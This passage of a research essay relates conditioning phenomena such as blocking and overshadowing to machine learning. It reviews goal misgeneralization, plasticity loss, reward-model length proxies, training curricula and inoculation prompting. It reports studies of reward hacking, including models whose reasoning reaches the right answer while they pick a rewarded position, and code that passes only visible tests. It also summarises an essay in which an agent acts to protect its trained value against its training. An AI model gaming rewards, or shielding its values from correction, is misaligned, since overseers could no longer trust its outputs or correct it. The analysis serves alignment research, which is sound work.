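This may be because the actor and critic need different information. Moving right was almost always the correct action, so the actor did not need to recognise the end of the level. The critic had to estimate how soon the reward would arrive, and the wall is useful for that. Whatever the cause, evidence that a critic relies on a proxy does not show that the actor does too.

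This experiment is closer to overshadowing than to blocking, because the wall and the coin were both present from the start. The agents went to the coin far more often when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels, so they could learn about it. But those levels also rewarded the agents for telling the coin from the wall, so the improvement does not measure how much the wall had interfered.

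Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the reward itself may permit an agent to rely on a proxy. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible total is 1, and the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the wall loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible result can produce that agent. The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but it does not model which solution training will find. Differences in salience or a head start could determine which solution that is.

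### General loss of plasticity

A network may learn slowly in a second stage because of loss of plasticity, meaning that earlier training has made it worse at learning anything. This can look like blocking, but it does not depend on which cues the first stage used.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem, in which agents overfit their early experience and fail to improve with later evidence. According to the slides for the work, *The Primacy Bias in Deep RL*, the experience of agents that failed to recover was still sufficient for learning. The main fault was therefore in the networks, although an agent that behaves badly also collects poor data, which could make recovery harder. The remedy was to reset the last few layers periodically while keeping the stored experience.

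*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found that deep networks trained on changing tasks can gradually get worse at learning until they learn no better than a shallow network. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have moved from early overfitting as an explanation to looking for measurable causes, such as growing weights and dead neurons, which no longer respond to any input.

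A good test for a general loss of plasticity uses new material unlike the earlier training data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. Models with 5 and 12 million parameters learned Vietnamese less efficiently after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million began to do so only after the seventh. The largest model, with 314 million, also declined eventually. The researchers reset the optimizer whenever the language changed, so running averages carried over from the previous language cannot explain the result.

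Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measured how much training first on other data, rather than on the target data, raises the final loss on the target. In small image classifiers, this increase shrank sharply as the networks grew. It persisted in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which ended with a higher loss on English if they had first trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. However, the comparison models had trained mainly on English throughout, so the others may have done worse partly because they trained on less English.

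Earlier training can also affect some material more than the rest. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, pretrained an image classifier on an uneven mixture of handwritten digits, then rewarded it for correct answers. The more uneven the mixture was, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits. Language models trained on easy and hard reasoning problems likewise improved mainly on the easy ones.

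This unevenness could arise without blocking. GRPO, the algorithm used in the digit experiment, learns from differences in reward between several answers to the same question. On a hard problem, a model may almost never earn the reward, and if every answer is wrong, there are no differences to learn from, even without a competing cue.

The following tests would help distinguish blocking by a familiar cue, A, from a general loss of plasticity. The entries describe learning about the new cue, B, in the second stage.

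| Test | Blocking by A | General loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Replace A with an unrelated cue in the first stage | Normal | Slow |
| Train B without A in the second stage | Normal | Slow |
| Change the outcome so that A no longer predicts it | Faster | Still slow |
| Reset the last layers before the second stage | Faster | Faster |

The last test cannot distinguish the two, because resetting the layers also removes A's head start. A failure to recover in the third test is also hard to interpret, because in the earlier calculation for a two-layer network, a larger outcome restored little learning even though blocking was the only cause of the poor learning.

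Brown and Young link their results to loss of plasticity. The results from their agents with unrelated goals are evidence against that being the main cause, although some general loss of plasticity may still have slowed both groups.

### Language models rewarded under a position shortcut

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar studied a similar choice between a proxy and an intended feature in language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (August 2026). They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used GRPO to reward correct answers. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A, while the control version used the same questions with shuffled options. Every reward was accurate, but in the first version a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

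The experiment used three seeds for each condition and tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After the biased training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose option A 99% of the time and had an accuracy of 26%, close to chance. The control model reached 67%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% accuracy to 31%. The largest Qwen models were much less affected.

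Some models still worked out the right answer before choosing the wrong option. The next table gives the share of test questions on which this happened, as judged by another language model. The last column gives this share for the biased models after 200 further training steps with shuffled options.

| Model | Shuffled options | Correct answer always A | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
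| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19% instead of 65.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model. On either measure, these models could often solve the problem, but their final choice did not depend on the solution. As in the recent reward models, the proxy outweighed an ability the models still had.

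The shortcut also affected other subjects. When Mishra and colleagues asked 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter models chose A for 72–80% of them after biased training, compared with 24–32% for the controls. Two of the three models still chose A about 84% of the time after the further training with shuffled options. The set of questions is small, but the result resembles the persistent values in the maze agents, because in both cases a preference from the first stage survived in situations that the second stage did not cover.

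The training schedule in this experiment may have produced blocking, although the experiment was not designed to test for it. The models first answered with a single letter and no reasoning, then gave the answer before the reasoning, and in the last stage reasoned before answering. A model that cannot reason before answering will get many problems wrong, but it can always get the answer right by choosing A. The models could therefore have learned this shortcut before the written solution became available as a cue. By the last stage, a model that always chose A would already receive the full reward for correctness, so it would have no error from which to learn to follow its own reasoning.

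One test of this explanation would be to compare a model trained through all three stages with one trained for the same number of steps only in the final format, on the same questions with the correct answer always at A. If the model trained only in the final format gave answers that followed its reasoning more often, the early stages had made the other model more likely to rely on the shortcut. If both models chose A equally often, the early stages were not needed for a model to learn the shortcut.

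## Ordering training data so that the intended feature is learned first

In blocking, a cue that already predicts the outcome reduces learning about cues added later, so a developer might try to have the reward model learn the intended feature first. The model would first train on decorrelated data, in which correctness predicts the preference label and length does not. It would then train on the usual data, in which the longer answer tends to be the correct one. By then it would already score most of the preferred answers higher, so little error would remain to drive learning about length.

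In a linear model with squared error, training on the intended feature first blocks the proxy completely. The intended feature enters the second stage with a strength of 1, so the joint trials produce no error and the proxy stays at 0. The Bradley-Terry loss gives weaker protection because its error never reaches zero. Suppose the first stage ends when the intended feature alone produces a score gap of 4, and the answers in each later pair differ by three units of the proxy and one unit of the intended feature. The proxy's contribution to the gap then grows nine times as fast as the intended feature's. After 10 units of joint training, the proxy contributes 0.9 and the intended feature 4.1. After about 800 units they contribute 4.5 each, and from then on the proxy leads. Without the first stage, the proxy would have led from the first step, so the first stage delays its lead for a long time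 but does not prevent it.

### What the plan requires

Teaching the intended feature first requires data in which a proxy, such as answer length, does not predict the label. Developers can select such data from existing comparisons. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), for example, draws more equal numbers of pairs won by the longer answer and pairs won by the shorter one. But selection shrinks the dataset and balances only the proxies that the developer has thought of and can measure. Mathematics problems are the easiest place to start because length is easier to separate from quality in them.

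Generating the missing examples creates another problem, which *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) analyses for images. Suppose a developer adds synthetic pairs in which short answers win, until length no longer predicts the label overall. A model that can distinguish synthetic pairs from real ones can still learn that short answers win in synthetic pairs and long ones win in real pairs. Qraitem and colleagues prove that no set of synthetic examples added to a biased dataset can avoid this, because the real examples remain as biased as before.

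The intended feature must also be learnable during the first stage. If it does not yet predict the label when the proxy arrives, a large error remains, and the network can reduce most of it by learning the proxy. Proxies tend to be easier to learn than intended features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a network in which a simple classifier could read the easy feature from the internal representation with at least 98% accuracy before any training, while the hard feature took many updates to learn. Removing the proxy may not be enough to make the intended feature learnable. Zhang and Liu's networks failed on the hardest examples of one task even with no misleading or irrelevant input. A developer could lengthen the first stage, but long training on a small balanced set makes memorisation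 more likely and may reduce the network's general ability to learn.

Finally, the model must still rely on the intended feature after later training. The correlated data usually far outnumber the decorrelated data, and Qraitem and colleagues concede that their networks may relearn the bias in the second stage. Brown and Young's maze agents kept their first-stage preferences, but nothing in the second stage contradicted them. In reward modeling, human labels sometimes contradict a first-stage preference for correctness, as when an annotator prefers a long wrong answer to a short right one.

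### Balanced data first in classifiers

The closest tests of the plan come from image and text classification. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) start training on a balanced subset, in which every combination of label and proxy is equally common. They then add the remaining examples a few at a time. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of label and proxy on which the network is least accurate.

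| Training | Waterbirds | Hair colour in celebrities | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, shuffled | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.7% |
| Balanced subset first, the rest gradually | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |
| All data first, then the last layer on balanced training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% |
| All data first, then the last layer on balanced validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |

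Training on the balanced subset first worked much better than shuffling. But on the two image datasets, training on the balanced subset alone gave most of the improvement, and on Waterbirds, putting balanced data last worked even better. The method in the last row had the advantage of extra data and retrained only one layer, so it is not an exact reversal of the order. Still, these results only mildly support putting balanced data first.

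The method also changes more than the order of the examples. The balanced examples stay in the training set throughout, so the network sees the rare combinations far more often than it would in a shuffled pass. The method adds new examples in small batches (ten at a time on Waterbirds), drawn as evenly as possible from all the groups. It then keeps the version of the network that did best on the worst group of a validation set, which could be a version from before the network came to rely on the proxy.

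A smaller experiment on artificial data better isolates the effect of order. The proxy agreed with the label in 98% of examples and was the stronger signal. After ordinary training, accuracy was 0% on examples where the proxy and label disagreed. When Deng and colleagues trained on the balanced subset first and then switched to the full dataset all at once, worst-group accuracy was 74%, even though the second stage used the same data as ordinary training. Adding the data gradually instead raised it to 93%.

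Their analysis explains why a head start can matter so much in a nonlinear network. In the two-layer network they study, a feature's strength x grows early in training roughly as

Δx = ηAx²

where A depends on the cube of the feature's signal strength and on how reliably it predicts the label. Whichever feature has the larger product of A and x takes off first. If the proxy's signal is twice as strong and almost always right, its A is about eight times larger, so the intended feature needs a head start of about eightfold. In balanced data the proxy's gradient cancels out, so the intended feature can gain that lead unopposed.

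Deng and colleagues attribute part of the protection to momentum, the running average of past gradients that many optimizers add to each step. On Waterbirds, clearing the momentum after the balanced stage soon made the model rely on the background again. On the artificial data, clearing it lowered performance by 6.5 percentage points when the rest of the data arrived at once, but by only 0.5 when they arrived gradually. Momentum with the common coefficient of 0.9 loses 99% of a past gradient within 44 steps, so it could protect the intended feature only briefly after each change in the data.

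Qraitem and colleagues tried a similar order with synthetic pictures. They trained a 50-layer image network on equal numbers of generated pictures of every combination, and then on biased real photographs. They compared this with a rival method that used almost the same data but mixed an equally large, balanced set of generated pictures into the real ones. The staged order matched or beat the mixture in every comparison across three datasets and several levels of bias, and beat it by more than 10% on one set of faces. The benefit may still have nothing to do with blocking. Qraitem and colleagues attribute it to the separate stages, which stop the network from using the difference between real and generated pictures as a cue.

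In language-model pretraining, introducing safety material later can work better than introducing it at the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material, such as refusals and harmful texts rewritten with explanations, at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Before that point, the models saw only safe text. Under ordinary sampling, the two later starts produced the safest base models, even though those models saw less safety material. An early start was best only with a search method that discards continuations likely to turn harmful. The experiment did not include a proxy that competed with the safety material, so it tested the effect of timing but not blocking.

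### A feature can dominate a representation without controlling the output

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann directly reversed the order in which a network naturally learns features. They trained a four-layer network to compute two unrelated features of 32-digit binary strings, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned both almost perfectly.

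Their follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that when the network learned both features together, the easy one explained over 50% of the variation in the network's last internal layer and the hard one about 5%. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the measurement. A network can compute the hard feature in several ways, and each encodes the four digits differently. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variation explained by all 16 patterns of those digits, the gap disappeared for networks trained on the hard feature first but stayed large for networks trained on both features at once. Training order therefore had a considerable effect on what the network represented.

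None of this shows that the network relied on the easy feature more, because a later layer can multiply a weak signal by a large weight. If the easy feature has a standard deviation of 3 and the hard one has a standard deviation of 1, the easy feature accounts for 90% of their combined variance, but output weights of 1 and 3 respectively would give them equal influence. Lampinen and colleagues tested each feature's influence by shifting the internal representation along that feature's direction. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature without changing its answer about the other, and the hard feature needed the smaller shift.

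The 2025 follow-up gives a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. An observer without the key could record every intermediate value and learn almost nothing about the calculation from the pattern of those values.

The experiment does not test blocking, because the two features never competed to predict the same label. But a feature's dominance in a representation can affect later competition. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. The more reliable both features were, the more the classifiers favoured the easy one.

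A newly added scoring head learns each feature's contribution at a speed proportional to the feature's variance. Under the linear overshadowing formula, if two features that explain 50% and 5% of the variance always appear together, the 50% feature ends up supplying 91% of the prediction. A reward model's scoring head, which is added to a pretrained network, starts in a similar position. Learning the intended feature first could therefore help by enlarging its representation, even if it does not produce blocking.

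### Preference curricula that run from easy to hard

Several groups have applied curriculum learning to preference data, presenting easy pairs before hard ones. A pair is easy when one answer is clearly better than the other. The plan proposes a different ordering.

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on AI-generated preferences. The first stage used contrastive pairs, which they made by prompting a language model to write one good answer and one bad one. The middle stages paired an ordinary answer with a deliberately good or bad one. The last stage paired two ordinary answers, which another model judged. They then used each reward model to train a language model with PPO, and GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under three orderings of the same data.

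| Order of the stages | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Random | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

Order clearly mattered, but the easy-to-hard curriculum may have worked best because of its last stage rather than its first. It ends with pairs of ordinary answers, which resemble those the reward model will score during PPO, while the reversed curriculum ends with artificially good and bad answers. Win rates also cannot show whether the reward model came to rely less on length, especially if the judge favors long answers.

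In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) ordered the training pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They sorted the pairs on a three-by-three grid, by how clear the preference was and how complex the prompt was, and moved diagonally from the easiest cell to the hardest. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 35.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a comparison with GPT-4, while standard DPO scored 28.6%. A control with the same number of stages but randomly assigned pairs scored 27.8%, so dividing the training into stages did not cause the gain. Longer answers are unlikely to explain all of it, because the score adjusts for length. However, the score does not measure which features the model learned to prefer.

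Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, came closer to measuring a proxy. They applied DPO to pairs whose quality ratings differed widely, then used the 7,387 pairs with the closest ratings for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the preferred answer. Their Llama model won 14.4% of length-adjusted comparisons, compared with 9.4% for standard DPO. They credit the final stage with counteracting the overlong answers that preference training encourages. But that stage changed both the order and the training objective, so the result doesn't show that order alone caused the gain.

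Showing large-margin pairs first might strengthen a proxy. Answers that differ greatly in quality probably also differ greatly in length, formatting and tone, and the reward model would learn the easiest of these differences first. Lin and colleagues' contrastive pairs follow the method behind RLCD, which favoured longer answers most among the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined. If pairs are easy because their answers differ in length, a model trained on easy pairs first will learn length first.

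None of these experiments tested this hypothesis, though results from Pang and colleagues offer a hint. One of their comparison methods discards the hardest pairs. On Llama, it raised the unadjusted win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but slightly lowered the length-adjusted rate, from 9.4% to 8.9%. The widening gap between the two rates suggests that the answers became longer without becoming better. The gap was far smaller with a Mistral model. A direct test would train one reward model on large-margin pairs and another on an equal number of small-margin pairs, then compare them on pairs matched for length.

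### Order compared with composition

Changing which examples the data contain can do more than changing their order. When the intended feature and the proxy always appear together with an outcome of 1, their starting strengths determine how that 1 is divided between them. Adding counterexamples in which the proxy appears alone with an outcome of 0 leaves only one solution, because the proxy's strength must be 0 to fit the counterexamples and the intended feature's must then be 1 to fit the other trials.

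The next table shows how quickly a linear model reaches it. Each cycle is one joint trial and one counterexample, and the learning rate is 0.3. Each pair of numbers gives the strengths of the intended feature and the proxy.

| Starting strengths | Joint trials only | 10 cycles with counterexamples | 30 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.83 and 0.09 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
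| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.70 and 0.17 | 0.98 and 0.01 |

Even a model that initially relies entirely on the proxy recovers. The underlying principle, which psychologists call relative validity, is that how much an animal learns about a cue depends on how well that cue predicts the outcome compared with the other cues present.

The order of joint trials and counterexamples does not affect the model's final strengths, as long as both kinds of trial keep recurring. A single block of counterexamples at the end is less effective because it amounts to extinction, in which a trained cue is presented without its outcome until the response fades. If joint training has left both strengths at 0.5, extinction lowers the proxy to 0 but leaves the intended feature at 0.5, because the rule does not change the strength of an absent cue. Another round of joint trials then splits the missing 0.5 equally, raising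 the intended feature to 0.75 and the proxy to 0.25. Each further round of extinction and joint training halves the intended feature's remaining shortfall.

In preference data, a tie between two answers that differ only in length is a counterexample to the rule that longer answers are better. If the model's weight on length is 4 and one answer is a unit longer, the model gives the longer answer a 98% chance of being preferred, when the target is 50%. This error of 0.48 lowers the weight during training, and the error shrinks to zero as the weight does. Pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one lower the weight on length more and also raise the weight on correctness.

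Overexpectation, in which two separately trained cues lose strength when they are presented together with a single outcome, would not work as a remedy because it does not separate the intended feature from the proxy. Suppose a reward model trained on numerical scores starts with a strength of 1 for both length (the proxy) and correctness (the intended feature), and then sees long, correct answers with a score of 1. If the two features are equally salient, both strengths fall to 0.5. If the proxy is three times as salient, its strength falls to 0.25 and that of the intended feature to 0.75. These figures are reversed if the intended feature is three times as salient. The size of each fall depends on salience, not on which feature the designers want. Once the strengths sum to 1, the prediction is correct and no error remains to change them further. Overexpectation does not occur when the model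 is trained on consistently labelled comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry update always widens the winner's lead.

Experiments on reward models confirm that the composition of the training data affects what they learn. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reduces bias in a reward model by reweighting its training pairs. Its baseline, which weighted pairs only by how many more words the winning answer had than the losing one, also raised accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style.

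Balancing training data by length does harm when annotators have good reasons to prefer longer responses. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which length-balanced data weakened the correlation between reward and length but also lowered overall agreement with human preferences. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. Counterexamples should therefore vary length while holding quality fixed, because merely equalising how often long and short responses win can train the model to give no credit for detail.

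### Refitting the reward as the model changes

Developers can find some counterexamples during training, because when a language model learns to exploit a proxy, its answers show which counterexamples the reward lacks. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses this approach in a system whose reward comes from a discriminator, a small classifier that separates expert answers from the language model's. The more an answer resembles the experts', the higher its reward. The experts were themselves language models, mainly GPT-5.1. The discriminator's inputs are eight features of an answer, including its length and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, along with the squares and products of these features.

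In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned to imitate the expert answers and then trained on this reward. With a fixed discriminator, which had given length a positive weight, average answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert answers averaged 532. The discriminator came to rate the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own. When the researchers kept refitting the discriminator on recent answers, length stayed near 648 tokens. The model trained with the refitted discriminator beat its original version in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.1% for the one trained with the fixed discriminator.

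Refitting the discriminator works here much as counterexamples do. Once the model writes overlong answers, the discriminator's new training data include many long answers that experts didn't write, so length no longer predicts whether an expert wrote the answer. An early preference for length is unlikely to persist because the discriminator has only 44 feature weights and each refit combines the initial data with recent answers. A large reward model that takes a few more gradient steps on new comparisons might keep more of its old preference.

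Removing length from the features worked almost as well. Without length, the model won 84.6% of comparisons when the discriminator was refitted and 83.7% when it was fixed. The main advantage of refitting is therefore that a developer does not need to know in advance which feature the model will exploit, although the discriminator must still be able to detect it. A single language model judged all the comparisons, and the published margins of error do not include variation between training runs.

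### Instilling a value early

A version of the ordering plan appears in shard theory, a view of reinforcement learning in which rewards build up many separate influences, called shards, on an agent's decisions. The 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* is about how to train an AI that makes diamonds, a simple stand-in for human values.

The agent starts from a pretrained network that already has a concept of diamonds. Early training rewards it for approaching diamonds. The trainers also swap in other objects and penalise the agent for approaching them, so that it does not learn to seek gems or shiny things instead. Harder tasks follow, from mazes to chess, and each ends with a reward near a diamond. According to the essay, the diamond concept "gradient starves" rival concepts that the agent acquires later, because decisions based on diamonds already earn the reward. Once the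 agent is clever enough to understand its own training, it acts to protect the value it places on diamonds.

Critics object that rewarding an agent for approaching diamonds does not teach it to think. Tasks that require thought will also reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent is also likely to acquire several goals related to diamonds, such as glitter, a particular cut or being close to a diamond. When it later reflects on its conflicting goals, the strongest one may not survive.

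The mathematics of blocking supports part of this criticism. An early value blocks later ones only while it predicts the reward. Every harder task that the agent at first fails produces new prediction errors, and anything that helps it succeed can then be reinforced too. The swapped objects are counterexamples to glitter and shape as proxies, so they should weaken both. But the agent is near a diamond whenever it receives a reward, so this training has no counterexample to closeness as a proxy. The essay itself predicts that the agent will keep some desire to be near diamonds and to see them.

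Brown and Young's results partly support the idea that an early value can last, but their agents were far too simple to test what happens when an agent reflects on its goals. Much of the disagreement is about that later stage, which conditioning does little to explain. The essay presents its plan as a plausible story with invented details.

### A controlled experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and measured their reliance on a proxy. One could do so with mathematics problems. Suppose the data contain 16,000 correlated pairs, in which the correct answer is longer, and 4,000 balanced pairs, in which it is longer half the time. Copies of the same pretrained network would make one pass through the data:

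| Group | Training data |
|---|---|
| Balanced first | 4,000 balanced pairs, then 16,000 correlated pairs |
| Balanced last | 16,000 correlated pairs, then 4,000 balanced pairs |
| Shuffled | The same 20,000 pairs in random order |
| No balanced pairs | 20,000 correlated pairs |
| More balanced pairs | 8,000 balanced and 12,000 correlated pairs, in random order |

The learning rate should stay constant. Developers usually lower it during training, which would give later pairs less influence and make the effect of their position hard to separate from the effect of their weight. The experimenter should also run the first two groups twice, once keeping the optimizer's running averages between stages and once resetting them, because Deng and colleagues found that this choice can matter.

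The tests would use new problems with three kinds of pair: a correct and an incorrect answer of equal length, a short correct answer and a long incorrect one, and a long correct answer and a short incorrect one. The equal-length pairs would measure how well the reward model recognises correctness, and the difference in results between the other two kinds would measure how much length affects its scores. *One Bias After Another* argues that length should make no difference when correctness is the same, not that the reward should ignore length altogether.

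If learning correctness first blocks learning about length, the balanced-first group should do better than the balanced-last group on short correct answers. If recent data matter more, the balanced-last group should do better. If only the composition of the data matters, the first three groups should perform alike, and the group with more balanced pairs should outperform all three. Testing the balanced-first group at the end of its first stage would show whether it had learned correctness by then. Without that test, a failure to block length would be weak evidence against the plan.

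Each experimental group needs several random seeds. Worst-group accuracy in ordinary training on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. With that much variation, ten seeds per experimental group would give a standard error of about one point for the difference between two experimental groups, small enough to reliably detect a difference of about three points.

The experimenter could then continue training the balanced-first models on new correlated pairs and test them at regular intervals. In the linear example at the start of this section, the proxy overtook the intended feature only after about 800 units of joint training, 14 times as long as the first stage. A short experiment could therefore make an order look successful even though it would fail in a longer run.

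## Supplying the unwanted cue during training

Inoculation prompting uses a temporary cue to block an unwanted behaviour, whereas training on the intended feature first is meant to make that feature block a proxy. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, train a language model on responses that show it, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model then shows the behaviour less than if it had trained on the same responses without the instruction.

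In terms of Kamin's design, the instruction is cue A, the ordinary request that comes with it is cue B, and the unwanted behaviour is the outcome. A model that follows instructions already produces the behaviour when asked, so A predicts the outcome before training begins. When training then presents A and B together, there should be little prediction error, so the model should learn only a weak association between B and the behaviour. The test presents B alone.

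No published work appears to compare inoculation prompting with Kamin's experiments, so the parallel is an interpretation. A commenter on *Inoculation prompting*, the online post that announced the first two papers on the method, comes close to the comparison by arguing that the prompt already makes the bad action likely, which leaves only a little gradient pressure towards it.

A small calculation shows what the parallel predicts. Suppose the log-odds of the behaviour are the sum of a general tendency and the instruction's effect. Training raises both at the same rate, which is proportional to one minus the probability of the behaviour. The general tendency starts at −4, which gives a probability of 2%, and training lasts 10 units.

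| Instruction during training | Behaviour before training, with the instruction | Behaviour after training, without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 82% |
| Irrelevant | 2% | 33% |
| Weak request | 50% | 7% |
| Strong request | 98% | 2% |

Through blocking, a request that elicits the unwanted behaviour more strongly protects better against learning it. An irrelevant instruction also protects, through overshadowing, because it appears in every training example and takes half of the learning. Overshadowing would weaken wanted behaviours too.

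### The first experiments

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits, which it carried over to unrelated conversations. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included a prompt about capitals instead, it later avoided capitals but still often answered in Spanish. The Spanish prompt also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller Qwen model.

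The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment, a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention faulty code did not reduce the misalignment.

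Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment with a counterpart to Kamin's first phase. They first trained a Qwen model to answer in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish under one of the two names. The name Bob reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as a direct request for Spanish did. The name Alice reduced the learning of capitals, but less than a direct request for capitals did. The names reduced learning only after the first phase had linked them to a behaviour, as blocking requires.

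In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether stronger requests protect better. They measured how much of the unwanted behaviour each prompt produced before training, then compared this with how well the prompt protected.

| Wanted ability | Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving coding problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
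| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with users who are wrong | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies | Harassing the reader | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Relying on mentions of ambience | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |

The restaurant task comes closest to the problem of proxy features. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings and the others always had low ones, while the test data reversed this pattern. A training prompt that described the pattern prevented most of the loss in accuracy. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead of ambience did much worse.

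The correlations support the blocking account, but they include neutral and irrelevant prompts, so they partly reflect the difference between asking for the behaviour and not asking. Some results also contradict the simplest version of the account, in which a cue can block only if it already predicts the behaviour. None of the prompts made the Qwen 2 model cheat on coding problems before training, because it followed instructions poorly, yet Wichers and colleagues found that some of them protected it from learning to cheat. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instruction early in training and the instruction then began to block, but the experiment did not test this.

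### A formula close to the Rescorla-Wagner rule

Wichers and colleagues also derive a formula for how much training changes a trait when the instruction is absent:

change = k (T* − Tₛ)

T* is the trait level that the training responses reward, and Tₛ is the level that the instruction produces before training. The factor k is the share of the learning that carries over to prompts without the instruction. If the training responses score 80 for a trait, the instruction already produces 70, and k is 1, training raises the trait by 10 points. Training without the instruction would raise it by 70 points in a model that starts at 10.

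The term in brackets is the outcome minus the prediction, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If the instruction and the ordinary request were equally salient, the rule would divide the learning equally between them and k would be 0.5. Wichers and colleagues measured k for GPT-4.1 mini in 32 cases covering eight traits and found it consistently close to 1. So in this test, little of the learning went to the instruction, and nearly all of the protection came from the smaller error.

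An instruction also blocks wanted traits that it happens to produce. When the training responses were playful and brief, an instruction to be brief let the model learn playfulness but almost no brevity. When the responses were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful kept the model from learning either trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

### Explaining away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe inoculation prompting as explaining away: the prompt accounts for the unwanted behaviour, so the model does not need to change to account for it. Their derivation starts from a standard result. If training maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point π₀, the best final model gives answer y to prompt x with probability proportional to

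π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

This equation also works in reverse. If the training answers follow a distribution q, then training on them is equivalent to maximising an implicit reward of

r(x, y) = β log [q(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

up to a term that does not depend on the answer. Now let s be an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Its contribution to an answer is the amount by which it raises the answer's log-probability before training:

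A(x, y) = log π₀(y|x, s) − log π₀(y|x)

Training on the same answers with the instruction present replaces π₀(y|x) in the implicit reward with π₀(y|x, s). The implicit reward therefore becomes r − βA, again up to a term that does not depend on the answer.

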